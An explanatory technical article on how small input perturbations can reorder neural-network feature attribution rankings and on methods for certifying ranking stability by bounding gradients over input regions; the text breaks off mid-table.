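# Certified robustness of feature attribution rankings in neural networks

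## Feature attributions and how small input changes reorder them

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a numerical score for how much it mattered to one prediction. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the inputs might be income, age and outstanding debt. Each image or loan applicant gets its own set of scores.

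People act on these lists. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, cite medical research that used saliency maps to highlight signs of disease in retinal photographs, and a system for analysing colon tumour slides that included a saliency map as one step. If the highlighted area moves when the photograph changes imperceptibly, a doctor has good reason to doubt the map.

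### The gradient as an importance score

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write S(x) for the score of the predicted class at input x. The gradient of S is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input, and each derivative measures how fast the score changes when that input alone moves a tiny amount. For a small change δ to the whole input,

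S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + δ₁·∂S/∂x₁ + δ₂·∂S/∂x₂ + …

A small edit to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot, which is the only reason to read the derivative as importance. But the derivative only describes how the score behaves near the input x. If the score has leveled off there, a pixel that contributed heavily to the prediction can have a derivative near zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to x, was developed largely to address this problem.

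Some methods keep the sign of the derivative, which shows whether raising the input raises or lowers the score. Others take the absolute value. The choice affects the order of the features. If three features have derivatives of 1, 2 and −5, the third ranks last by signed value and first by absolute value.

People mostly read the order of the scores, since a value such as a derivative of 0.004 means little to anyone. Levine and colleagues observe that saliency maps nearly always appear in normalised form, commonly with the highest values clipped so that more than a few pixels are visible. Rescaling changes every score but keeps the order, and clipping creates ties at the top but never lifts a lower score above a higher one. For this reason, researchers often compare two attributions by their rankings. The simplest measure is top-k intersection, the share of the k highest-scoring features that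 are still among the k highest after the input changes. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists it alongside Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients, which compare whole rankings.

### Why the ranking can jump

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z). Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, every step in the network is linear, so the score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, each with its own linear function. The gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces, although the score is continuous there.

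Two neurons are enough to show it. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, x₂ − 1).

Near the point (1, 1), the first neuron is on, and the second turns on only when x₂ exceeds 1. The gradient is (2, 1) below that threshold, so the first feature ranks higher, and (2, 4) above it, so the second does. Moving from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) reverses the ranking but raises the output by less than 2%, from 2.99 to 3.04.

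This example does not show whether real images lie close to such borders. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) supplied the early evidence on that question in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (published at AAAI in 2019). They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image network, classified correctly, and for each one looked for a nearby image with the same predicted class and a very different attribution.

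Nearby inputs are those in the input region, which is usually every point within some radius of the original. The radius is measured with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Ghorbani and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value and makes the region a box. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, ordinary Euclidean length, which makes it a ball. Radii in the two norms are easy to confuse, but for images they can differ greatly. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a change of ε in every value has ℓ∞ size ε and ℓ2 size of about 388ε.

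The search started from the original image and took 300 small steps. Each step moved every value slightly in the direction that lowered the total score of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, then moved the result back into the box if it had left. Among the images whose predicted class had not changed, the search returned the one whose attribution had changed most. Inside a linear piece the gradient is constant, so its derivative is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched on a copy of the network with a smooth approximation in place of the ReLU, then tested the images they found on the original network.

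The random baseline added or subtracted 8 at each pixel, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing neuron activations with those at a reference input. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in an image of that size would share about 2%, so the maps were still related to the originals, though they had lost most of their top pixels. Directed searches changed the rankings far more than random noise did, again with the same predicted class and little change in the network's confidence. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to disturb.

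Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility lies in the network rather than in the attribution methods, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image and the two sensitivities differ. This seems right for plain gradients, but it complicates comparisons between attribution methods. *Rethinking Robustness* objects that tests built on adversarial attacks depend on how robust the model itself is, so a poor result may reflect the classifier more than the method under test.

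### Curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the effect to non-linearity combined with the large number of inputs. For a smooth score S, a small input change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They analyzed a single neuron, S = g(w·x), with weights w and a smooth activation g. Each feature's attribution then changes by the relative amount (w·δ)·g″/g′. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the Euclidean length of w held fixed, that sum can grow as the square root of the number of inputs. Consistent with this, attributions for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, were harder to disturb than those for ImageNet images.

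But this relative change is the same for every feature, so a single neuron's scores grow or shrink together and their ranking stays the same. The calculation explains why gradients change size, but not the reordering found in the experiment. Reordering requires at least two neurons whose weights point in different directions, as in the small network above.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave an account that deals with direction. They first chose a target map, such as that of a cat photograph, and altered a photograph of a dog until its map resembled the cat's, rather than just disrupting the dog's map. They did this for six attribution methods with 100 images each on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The predicted class never changed, and the output vector typically moved by about 0.001.

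An attacker can change a gradient-based attribution map without changing the prediction by moving the input along a surface of constant class score. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction stays the same where the surface is flat and changes quickly where the surface bends sharply. The attacker therefore looks for a place where the surface bends. Similarly, a walker who follows a contour line on a hillside stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the line bends.

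Dombrowski and colleagues bounded how much the normalised gradient can change between two points on the same contour of the network's output. The change is at most the largest curvature in the neighbourhood times the distance along the contour. The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat facets that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no useful limit for such a network. They therefore proved the bound for networks with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), which is a ReLU with a rounded corner. There the curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so a smaller β, which rounds the corner more, lowers the bound. The attacks show that particular images are fragile, which a high bound alone cannot show.

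### Attributions in 2026

The problem persists beyond older networks such as SqueezeNet and VGG-16, though its size depends heavily on the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the perturbation that most changed the direction of the gradient map. They used Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with inputs scaled to unit variance and an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is 0.0026 standard deviations per value when spread evenly over the image. The average shift was 0.61 on a scale that ends at 2, a rotation of roughly 35 degrees, for a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) with no special training. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, it was 0.11, or about 6 degrees. The ResNet figure has a reported spread of 0.5, so individual images presumably differed a great deal.

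Those figures measure changes in direction, not in rank. A turn of 6 degrees can still reorder pixels whose scores are close together, and with 150,528 pixels, many scores must be close. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that, for a model that distinguishes generated images from real ones, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 was enough to reorder pixel importance "almost arbitrarily" under three gradient-based methods. Attention rollout, which builds its map from a transformer's attention weights, stayed almost unchanged in a separate stability test. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by gradients, rose with the model's accuracy for VGG-16 and ResNet50.

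### Searching for a reordering and proving there is none

Every result so far comes from trying perturbations. Finding one that reorders the features proves that the ranking for that image is not stable in that region, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the ranking is stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues ran ten steps of search per image for the gradient methods, and a longer or better search might have turned the transformer's maps further than 6 degrees.

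The two-neuron network shows how easily a search can miss a ranking reversal. If the explained input is (1, 0.5) and the region is the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.51 around it, the ranking reverses wherever x₂ exceeds 1. This part of the ball lies at its edge and makes up about one six-hundredth of its area. A hundred random trials would miss it about 85% of the time, making the ranking appear stable.

Levine and colleagues define R* as the smallest overlap between the original top-k set and the top-k set at any point in the region. Every perturbed image in the region gives an overlap of at least R*, so a search over such images can only give an upper bound on R*. Computing R* exactly requires solving a non-convex minimisation problem, which they consider likely intractable for most modern classifiers. They instead compute a proven lower bound. If the worst image found keeps 700 of the top 1,000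 pixels and the proven lower bound is 400, the true worst case is between 400 and 700.

The proven minimum is a sound bound, which is a lower or upper limit that the true value never crosses anywhere in the region. The gradient of a fixed ReLU network has such bounds because the network has finitely many linear pieces and so finitely many gradients. The gradient therefore cannot change by an arbitrarily large amount, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the attack papers as showing that an attribution can.

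In the small example, if the ball around (1, 0.5) has any radius below 0.5, x₂ − 1 is negative at every point in it. The second neuron therefore stays off, the first stays on, and the gradient is (2, 1) throughout. The inequality covers every input in the ball, so no sampling is needed. Lee and colleagues (2019) certified gradient maps for real ReLU networks in this way, by calculating a radius within which the network stays on a single linear piece. At radius 0.51 in the example, the proof fails because the ball contains a point where the ranking reverses. But sound bounds may be loose, and a proof that relies on loose bounds can also fail in a region where the ranking never changes.

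## What a ranking certificate states

In the two-neuron network, the proof that the gradient stays at (2, 1) also proves the simplest statement about a ranking, that one feature stays above another. Write a_i(x′) for the attribution score of feature i at an input x′, and B for the input region. Feature i ranks above feature j throughout the region if

a_i(x′) > a_j(x′) for every x′ in B.

A ranking certificate is a proof of this statement, or of a larger statement about many features.

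The inequality compares two scores at the same input. Suppose feature 1 scores between 1 and 3 over the region, and feature 2 scores half as much as feature 1 at every input. Feature 2 then reaches 1.5 at some inputs, which is higher than feature 1's score at others, but feature 1 ranks above feature 2 at every input.

The inequality also has to hold at every input, not just most. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines explanation thickness as the probability that two features keep their order at random points around the explained input. In the ball of radius 0.51 from the earlier example, the ranking reverses in about one six-hundredth of the area, so the thickness would be above 0.998, but a certificate is impossible.

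### From one pair to a whole ranking

Number the features by their rank at the explained input, so that feature 1 has the highest score and feature n the lowest. Researchers have certified, or could certify, several statements about the whole list:

- Complete order: a₁(x′) > a₂(x′) > … > aₙ(x′) at every x′ in B.
- Tiered order: every feature in a higher tier outscores every feature in a lower one, as when features 1 and 2 both stay above feature 3. The order within a tier is free.
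- Unchanged top-k set: features 1 to k remain the k highest, in any order.
- Containment: features 1 to k all remain among the k₂ highest, where k₂ is larger than k.
- Minimum overlap: at least m of the features 1 to k are among the k highest at every x′.

A complete order implies every tiered order that agrees with it. An unchanged top-k set is a tiered order with two tiers. It is equivalent to a minimum overlap of k, and it implies containment for any larger k₂. But an unchanged set for one k does not imply an unchanged set for another. For example, if features 1 and 2 swap ranks, the top-2 set stays the same but the top-1 set changes.

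Containment of the original top k pixels in the new top k₂ implies a minimum overlap of 2k − k₂ between the original and new top k. For example, if the original top 15 pixels always stay in the top 20, only five other pixels can be in that top 20. Even if all five are in the new top 15, ten of the original pixels remain there. An overlap of ten does not imply containment, because the other five original pixels can drop to the bottom of the list.

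The number of comparisons is a poor guide to difficulty. A complete order needs only n − 1 comparisons (150,527 for an ImageNet picture), one for each pair of neighbours in the list, because the rest follow. By Chen and colleagues' count, an unchanged top-k set involves k(n − k) pairs, or about 150 million for the top 1,000 pixels. Yet the complete order is the stronger statement, since a single swap between two unimportant pixels breaks it.

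Even requiring only that the top-k set stay the same can be too strict, because the pixels ranked k and k + 1 may have almost equal scores, and swapping them hardly changes the map. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the containment guarantee for this reason. In its example of a no-entry sign, an attack at about twice the certified radius removed only one of the top 15 locations.

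Containment in the top k does not always reduce to a list of certified pairs. Suppose there are three features, and feature 1 falls below feature 2 at some inputs and below feature 3 at others, but never below both at once. Feature 1 always stays in the top two, although its order relative to each of the other features changes.

A guarantee of minimum overlap can follow from guarantees about pairs of pixels, and Levine and colleagues prove it that way. To guarantee that 700 of the top 1,000 pixels remain, they show that the original top 700 all stay above every pixel originally ranked 1,300th or lower. If any of those low-ranked pixels enters the new top 1,000, the original top 700 rank above it and must be there too. If none does, only the 299 pixels originally ranked 1,001 to 1,299 can enter, so at least 701 of the original 1,000 remain.

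### What has to be fixed first

These statements require exact definitions of the scores and the region. The network's weights, the attribution method, and the method's settings (such as the reference input for integrated gradients) are fixed.

A ranking certificate must also specify whether the explained output is a class's probability or its raw score, because the feature ranking can differ between the two. Chen and colleagues differentiate the probability of the predicted class, whereas other researchers differentiate its raw score, which the network later converts to a probability. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is proportional to the first class's raw-score gradient minus the second's. If those gradients are (3, 2) and (2, 0), feature 1 ranks first by raw score, but the difference is (1, 2), so feature 2 ranks first by probability.

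Rankings by signed score and by absolute score need separate certificates. With scores of (−3, 2), feature 2 ranks first by signed value and feature 1 by absolute value. If the first score rises to −1.9, the signed order stays the same but the absolute order reverses. A proof that uses signed scores therefore does not certify the ranking in a heatmap of absolute values, unless the signs are also known throughout the region.

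A ranking certificate must specify the norm and radius of the region it covers, and the units of the input. A certificate for the ℓ∞ box of radius ε also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, because the ball lies inside the box. A certificate for the ℓ2 ball of radius ε covers ℓ∞ boxes only up to radius ε/√d, where d is the number of input features.

A ranking certificate also needs a rule for ties. Gu et al. and Levine et al. prove that one score is at least as high as another, which allows ties. If a network ignores two of its inputs, both have a gradient of zero everywhere, so each one's score is provably at least as high as the other's. Such a proof guarantees an unchanged top-k set only if ties go to the feature that originally ranked higher. For gradients of a ReLU network, the score must also be defined at kinks, where the ordinary derivative does not exist.

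### Why the predicted class needs its own certificate

A ranking certificate usually concerns the scores for one chosen class, and it can hold at inputs where the network predicts a different class. Take a classifier with two linear class scores,

S_A = 2x₁ + x₂ and S_B = 3x₂.

At (1, 0.9) the scores for A and B are 2.9 and 2.7, so the classifier predicts A. The gradient of S_A is (2, 1) everywhere, so the first feature ranks above the second for class A at any radius. But at (1, 1.1) the scores are 3.1 and 3.3, and the classifier predicts B. The gradient of S_B is (0, 3), so the second feature ranks first in an explanation of the new prediction.

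The explanation of the prediction was unstable even though the ranking for class A was stable. Certifying the explanation of a prediction requires proof that both the predicted class and the ranking for that class stay the same. Gu and colleagues point out that their bound does not certify the classifier, and that the smaller of the certified radii for the class and the ranking covers both. In the linear example, the classifier changes its prediction at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so the joint radius is also about 0.07, even though the ranking radius is unlimited.

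In real networks, the ranking is usually harder to certify than the predicted class. Gu and colleagues found that the certified radii for the ranking were almost always smaller than those for the class. A certificate for the class cannot replace one for the ranking, because the attacks on saliency maps left the predicted class unchanged.

Some researchers restrict the guarantee to inputs that keep the original predicted class. This fits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, the case Chen and colleagues consider. Anyone relying on this guarantee still has to check the prediction at each new input, because the guarantee does not cover inputs where the class has changed.

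### Order and similarity

Many robustness studies measure how far an attribution moves, using its Euclidean distance or its angle from the original, but neither measure determines whether the ranking changes. If every score doubles, the distance is large but the ranking is identical. If two features score 0.501 and 0.499, they swap places if each score moves 0.002 toward the other.

Doubling the scores doesn't change the angle, but the angle can still fail to reflect the ranking. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0.8) and (1, 0.01, 0.001) have the same order, yet the angle between them is about 50 degrees. Chen and colleagues show the opposite case with two altered saliency maps of an image, where the map closer to the original in norm kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92%.

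The best-known bound on similarity comes from Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*. They consider the matrix of derivatives of the attribution scores with respect to the inputs, which for a plain gradient is the matrix of second derivatives. Its largest singular value, ξ, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input change. For an input change of ℓ2 size at most ε, their bound is

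‖a(x′) − a(x)‖₂ ≤ ξε.

A further formula converts this distance into a limit on the angle.

The inequality assumes that the attribution changes linearly within the region, which is only approximately true. In Wang and Kong's ℓ2 tests, up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions fell outside the bound, depending on the dataset and the model. They then multiplied the bound by a correction factor, which they estimated for each image from the actual change at one perturbed input. No attacked attribution exceeded the corrected bound, but these tests do not prove that it always holds.

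A sound bound on distance would prove the order of some pairs of scores. If the attribution can move by at most T in Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·T, so any pair further apart than that keeps its order. Few pairs in an image are that far apart. For CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, Wang and Kong report average limits of 3.8 to 4.8 degrees across six models on how far the attribution can turn. In a map of 3,072 scores scaled to length 1, a typical score is about 0.018. A turn of 3.8 degrees can change the difference between two scores by about 0.094, roughly five times the typical score, so a limit this small still does not prove the order of most pixels.

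Wang and Kong find that models with more stable rankings under attack tend to have smaller angle bounds. The angle is therefore useful for comparing models, but it does not certify the attribution ranking for any particular image.

### Four sources of uncertainty in a score

An attribution score reported as an interval, such as 0.2 to 0.4, can reflect uncertainty about the input, the computation, random sampling or the trained model. Only an interval that covers changes in the input supports the certificates defined above. Gu and colleagues compute such intervals, with the score of each map location staying between the two limits for every image in the box. More computation may tighten the limits, but they cannot meet if the score varies over the region.

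An interval can also reflect an unfinished calculation at a single input. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scores a feature by the average change in the model's output when the feature's actual value becomes known. The average covers all subsets of the other features, and background data or a fixed baseline fills in the values that remain unknown. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n features in total, so checking them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

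*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) bounds a feature's effect for a whole group of subsets at once, then splits the group and bounds each part again. Suppose the effect lies between −1 and 3 over all subsets. Splitting the subsets by whether they include some other feature gives two groups of equal weight. If the effect lies between 1 and 3 in one group and between −1 and 0 in the other, the average must lie between 0 and 1.5. Further splits narrow the interval until only the exact score remains.

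Boetius and colleagues computed exact scores in 34 seconds for a small image network whose features were 64 blocks of pixels, although those blocks have 2⁶⁴ subsets. The method handled many subsets together because the network's output was constant across them. For tabular data, averaging over 100 background examples, they computed exact scores for up to 25 features within a ten-minute limit. They also bounded the scores for a 60-feature dataset to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. Difficulty depends on more than the number of features, since the method failed on three datasets with fewer than 60.

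If the intervals bounding two features' importance scores do not overlap, the order of those features is proven at the explained input, without computing the exact scores. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes an algorithm for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. The algorithm refines the bounds on each feature's importance only until they determine the complete ranking. But even an exact SHAP score at one input gives no information about the score at a neighbouring input.

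Scores also vary because of random sampling. Most software estimates SHAP from a random selection of subsets, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs at random points near the input, also gives different scores from run to run. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents one test for the top-k set and another for the order within it. Each test controls the probability that the reported result differs from the one the method would give without sampling error. A user can require, for example, that the reported top five be correct with 90% probability.

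Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input and measured how much the features' score distributions overlapped. Their k-stability is the largest k for which every pair among the top k features is nearly free of overlap. This differs from requiring the top-k set to stay the same, because the definition does not compare the top k with the features below them. Unless k covers the whole list, feature k + 1 must overlap with at least one of the top k; otherwise k would be larger.

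They also tested whether the top k features as a group were separate from the rest. For LIME on a dataset of customer departures, the top six were stable in this sense for about 60% of the inputs and the top four for about 30%. Conti and colleagues caution that a method can reach the maximum k-stability while being completely unfaithful to the model. A method that returned the same arbitrary list of distinct scores on every run would do so.

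A certificate for an input region can also be subject to sampling error. Levine and colleagues estimate average scores from a finite number of noisy copies of the image, so their guarantee covers every input in the ball but holds only with a stated probability.

Finally, training could have produced a different model. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a decision tree's structure fixed and calculate how a few extra training cases of unknown class would change its SHAP scores. A leaf where 20 of 60 training cases belong to the target class predicts a probability of 1/3. One extra case changes that to 20/61 or 21/61, depending on its class. The user chooses how many cases to add in total, and the method finds how to distribute them among the leaves to change each score the most. Retraining from scratch can change more than the leaf values.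 Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

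## Bounding a network's gradient over an input region

If no neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off within the input region, the network's gradient is constant there, and so is any ranking based on it. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* how to compute the radius within which no neuron switches.

### Regions where no neuron switches

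A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum plus constant that enters its ReLU. As long as no earlier neuron switches, the pre-activation is a linear function of the network's input, so the points where it equals zero form a flat surface. Let z be the pre-activation at the explained input and ∇z its gradient with respect to the input. The ℓ2 distance from the input to the surface is

|z| / ‖∇z‖₂,

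and the smallest of these distances over all neurons is the certified radius. The formulas for later neurons change once an earlier neuron switches, but all of them hold up to the nearest surface. For an ℓ∞ box, the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z replaces its Euclidean length.

For the earlier two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), the formula gives distances of 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.12 and 0.5/1 = 0.5. The smaller distance is the radius found before.

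Lee and colleagues computed these radii for a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the median ℓ2 radius over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level (about 0.004) moves at least three-quarters of the images out of their certified balls. No two test images lay on the same linear piece.

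The calculation needs the gradient of every neuron, not just of the output. Lee and colleagues obtain these gradients by freezing each neuron in its current state, which makes the network linear. They then run the frozen network once on an input of all zeros and once for each input value, with that value set to one and the rest to zero. Subtracting the all-zeros result from each of the others gives the derivative of every neuron with respect to that input value. This required too much computation for their photographs of 299 × 299 × 3 values, so for those they measured gradient changes at sampled points, without certifying a bound.

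A constant gradient is also a much stronger condition than a stable ranking, because many changes to the gradient don't change the order of its entries. The certified region can end where a single neuron switches, even if that neuron has almost no influence on the output. A proof for a larger region has to allow neurons to switch and bound the resulting change in the gradient.

### Bounding forward, then multiplying backward

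Take a network with three inputs,

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1) + ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1),

at the point x = (0, 0, 0). Both neurons are on there, and the gradient is (4, 3, 0.5). The ℓ∞ distance at which the first neuron can switch is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. For the second it is 0.1/4, or 0.025. The constant-gradient argument therefore fails beyond a radius of 0.025. Let the input region be the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.1.

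The general algorithm first bounds every pre-activation, moving forward from the input. In a box of radius ε, a weighted sum can differ from its value at the centre by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The first pre-activation is 1 at the centre and stays between 0.65 and 1.35, so its neuron is on throughout the box. The second is 0.1 at the centre and ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, so its neuron is unstable.

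In a deeper network, the bounds for one layer determine the bounds for the next. If a pre-activation lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The upper bound of the next weighted sum combines the upper bounds of outputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of outputs with negative weights. Loose bounds on a pre-activation can include zero when its true values do not, and the algorithm then has to treat the neuron as unstable although it never switches, which makes the result weaker but still valid.

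The rest of the algorithm runs backward from the output. Suppose the network has n layers, with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ. Let D_i be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Let J_i hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the values entering layer i. The chain rule gives

Jₙ = Wₙ and J_i = J_(i+1) D_i W_i.

The last matrix, J₁, has one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's score. At a single input, every entry of D_i is 0 or 1. Over a region, the entry for an unstable neuron becomes the interval [0, 1], and the matrix multiplication continues with intervals. Multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its lower and upper ends, and adding two intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends.

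In the example, J₂ is (1, 1), because the output is the plain sum of the two neurons. D₁ has entries 1 and [0, 1]. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives

- feature 1: 1 × 2 + [0, 1] × 2 = [2, 4]
- feature 2: 1 × 1 + [0, 1] × 2 = [1, 3]
- feature 3: 1 × 0.5 + [0, 1] × 0 = [0.5, 0.5]

These intervals are as narrow as possible because the gradient reaches both ends of each one. It is (2, 1, 0.5) at (−0.1, −0.1, 0), where the second neuron is off, and (4, 3, 0.5) at the centre. Feature 3 must rank last, but the intervals for features 1 and 2 overlap, so they don't determine the order of those two. The intervals also allow combinations such as (2, 3, 0.5), which is not the gradient at any point, because they bound each derivative separately.

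*RecurJac* (2018) describes an algorithm for bounding a network's gradient over an input region that improves on the earlier Fast-Lip method. For the last hidden layer, RecurJac multiplies each unstable neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight. It adds positive products only to the upper bound and negative products only to the lower bound.

The same recursion works for other activation functions if the range of the activation's slope replaces [0, 1]. For softplus with β = 10, the slope at the second neuron would lie between about 0.05 and 0.99. Softplus slopes are never exactly 0 or 1, the values that make stable ReLU neurons easy to handle.

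*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verification algorithm as complete if it confirms every property that holds. Interval propagation gives sound bounds but is not complete.

### The gradient at a kink

At a kink, the Clarke Jacobian replaces the missing gradient with a set. The set at a point x contains every limit of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching x, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For a ReLU, the set is {0} for negative inputs, {1} for positive inputs and [0, 1] at zero.

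In the three-input network, the second neuron's kink lies where 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1 = 0. At those points of the box, the Clarke Jacobian contains every vector (2 + 2t, 1 + 2t, 0.5) with t between 0 and 1, and all of these vectors lie within the three intervals above. In general, if a closed interval contains a derivative wherever that derivative exists, it also contains all limits and weighted averages of its values, so a sound gradient bound also holds at the kinks.

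However, software can return a value outside the Clarke Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, so the chain rule gives a slope of 2 at x = 0.

The error arises because two neurons have their kinks at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this error cannot occur in a network in general position. The kinks of such a network do not coincide in special ways, so with d inputs, at most d of them can meet at one point. Applying the chain rule with every value from 0 to 1 as the derivative of each ReLU at its kink then gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian. Almost every choice of weights puts a network in general position.

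### How intervals lose precision

The function

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

also equals x. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, so that both neurons are unstable. By the chain rule, the slope is s₁ + s₂, where each s is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The two minus signs in the second term cancel. Interval arithmetic lets s₁ and s₂ vary independently from 0 to 1 and gives a slope anywhere in [0, 2]. But at every x other than zero exactly one neuron is on, so the slope is always 1.

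The forward half of the algorithm has the same weakness. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is at most 1, but adding the upper limits of the two terms gives 2. Linear bounds remove this error. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels and the upper limit is 1.

Linear bound propagation applies this idea to whole networks. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and expresses later values as linear functions of earlier ones, back to the input. It inserts the limits of the input region only after reaching the input. Tighter limits on the pre-activations leave fewer neurons marked as unstable, which also improves the gradient bounds.

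Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use linear bounds in the backward half as well. The difficult step there is a product JD, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to one neuron's output and D is that neuron's state. Suppose the neuron is unstable and J can lie anywhere between a negative number L and a positive number U. Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two lines,

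L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ JD ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L),

and prove that no other straight lines are tighter. *RecurJac* uses the constants L and U as the limits, whatever the value of J. On a plot of JD against J, the two lines enclose exactly half the area of the rectangle that those constants enclose.

The larger gain comes from keeping J in the formula, because terms that contain J can cancel. Let L be −1.5 and U be 1.5, and suppose J is the same for two neurons. One is unstable and gives an input a weight of 1. The other is always on and gives the same input a weight of −1. Together they contribute JD − J to that input's derivative. Constant limits on each term bound the sum between −3 and 3. The lines put JD between 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. Subtracting J gives bounds of −0.5J − 0.75 and −0.5J + 0.75, so the sum always lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which are its exact limits.

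But the lines do not tighten the bounds on g(x). In that network, J is a fixed number for each neuron because no other hidden layer separates the neurons from the output. All the looseness comes from D, which the relaxation allows to take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of x. For a network with one hidden layer, the lines and the constant limits therefore give the same gradient bounds if both start from the same pre-activation limits.

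### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch and bound tightens bounds by dividing the problem into cases. Shi and colleagues choose an unstable neuron and compute one set of bounds with it on and another with it off. They then split the cases with the loosest bounds in the same way. The loosest bound among the remaining cases is always valid for the whole region, so the search can stop at any time.

In the three-input network, one split is enough. The gradient is exactly (2, 1, 0.5) when the second neuron is off and exactly (4, 3, 0.5) when it is on. In general, k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, so the order of the splits matters. Shi and colleagues score each neuron by the area between its two lines, multiplied by the product's coefficient in the final bound, and split the highest-scoring neurons first.

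Splitting neurons still does not tighten the bound on the slope of g(x). As Shi and colleagues describe it, a split changes only the limits of the neuron it divides. The four combinations of on and off states for the two neurons give slopes of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The slope of 2 would require x and −x to be positive at once, but the calculation does not exclude that case, so the bound stays at [0, 2]. Dividing the input range at zero works better because only one neuron is on in each half. For an image with thousands of pixels, though, dividing the input range soon produces far too many boxes.

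### Tightness and running time

Shi and colleagues tested their method by bounding local Lipschitz constants. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a region. When both changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the constant equals the largest sum of absolute derivatives of any class's output at any point in the region. For the three-input network in the box of radius 0.1, it is 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5.

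The table gives average upper bounds over the first 100 test images of each dataset, and running times in seconds where Shi and colleagues report them. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The simplest method multiplies the norms of each layer's weights and uses no information about the region.

| Method | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers |
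|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 | 80,240 | 1,707,253 | 365,293,440 |
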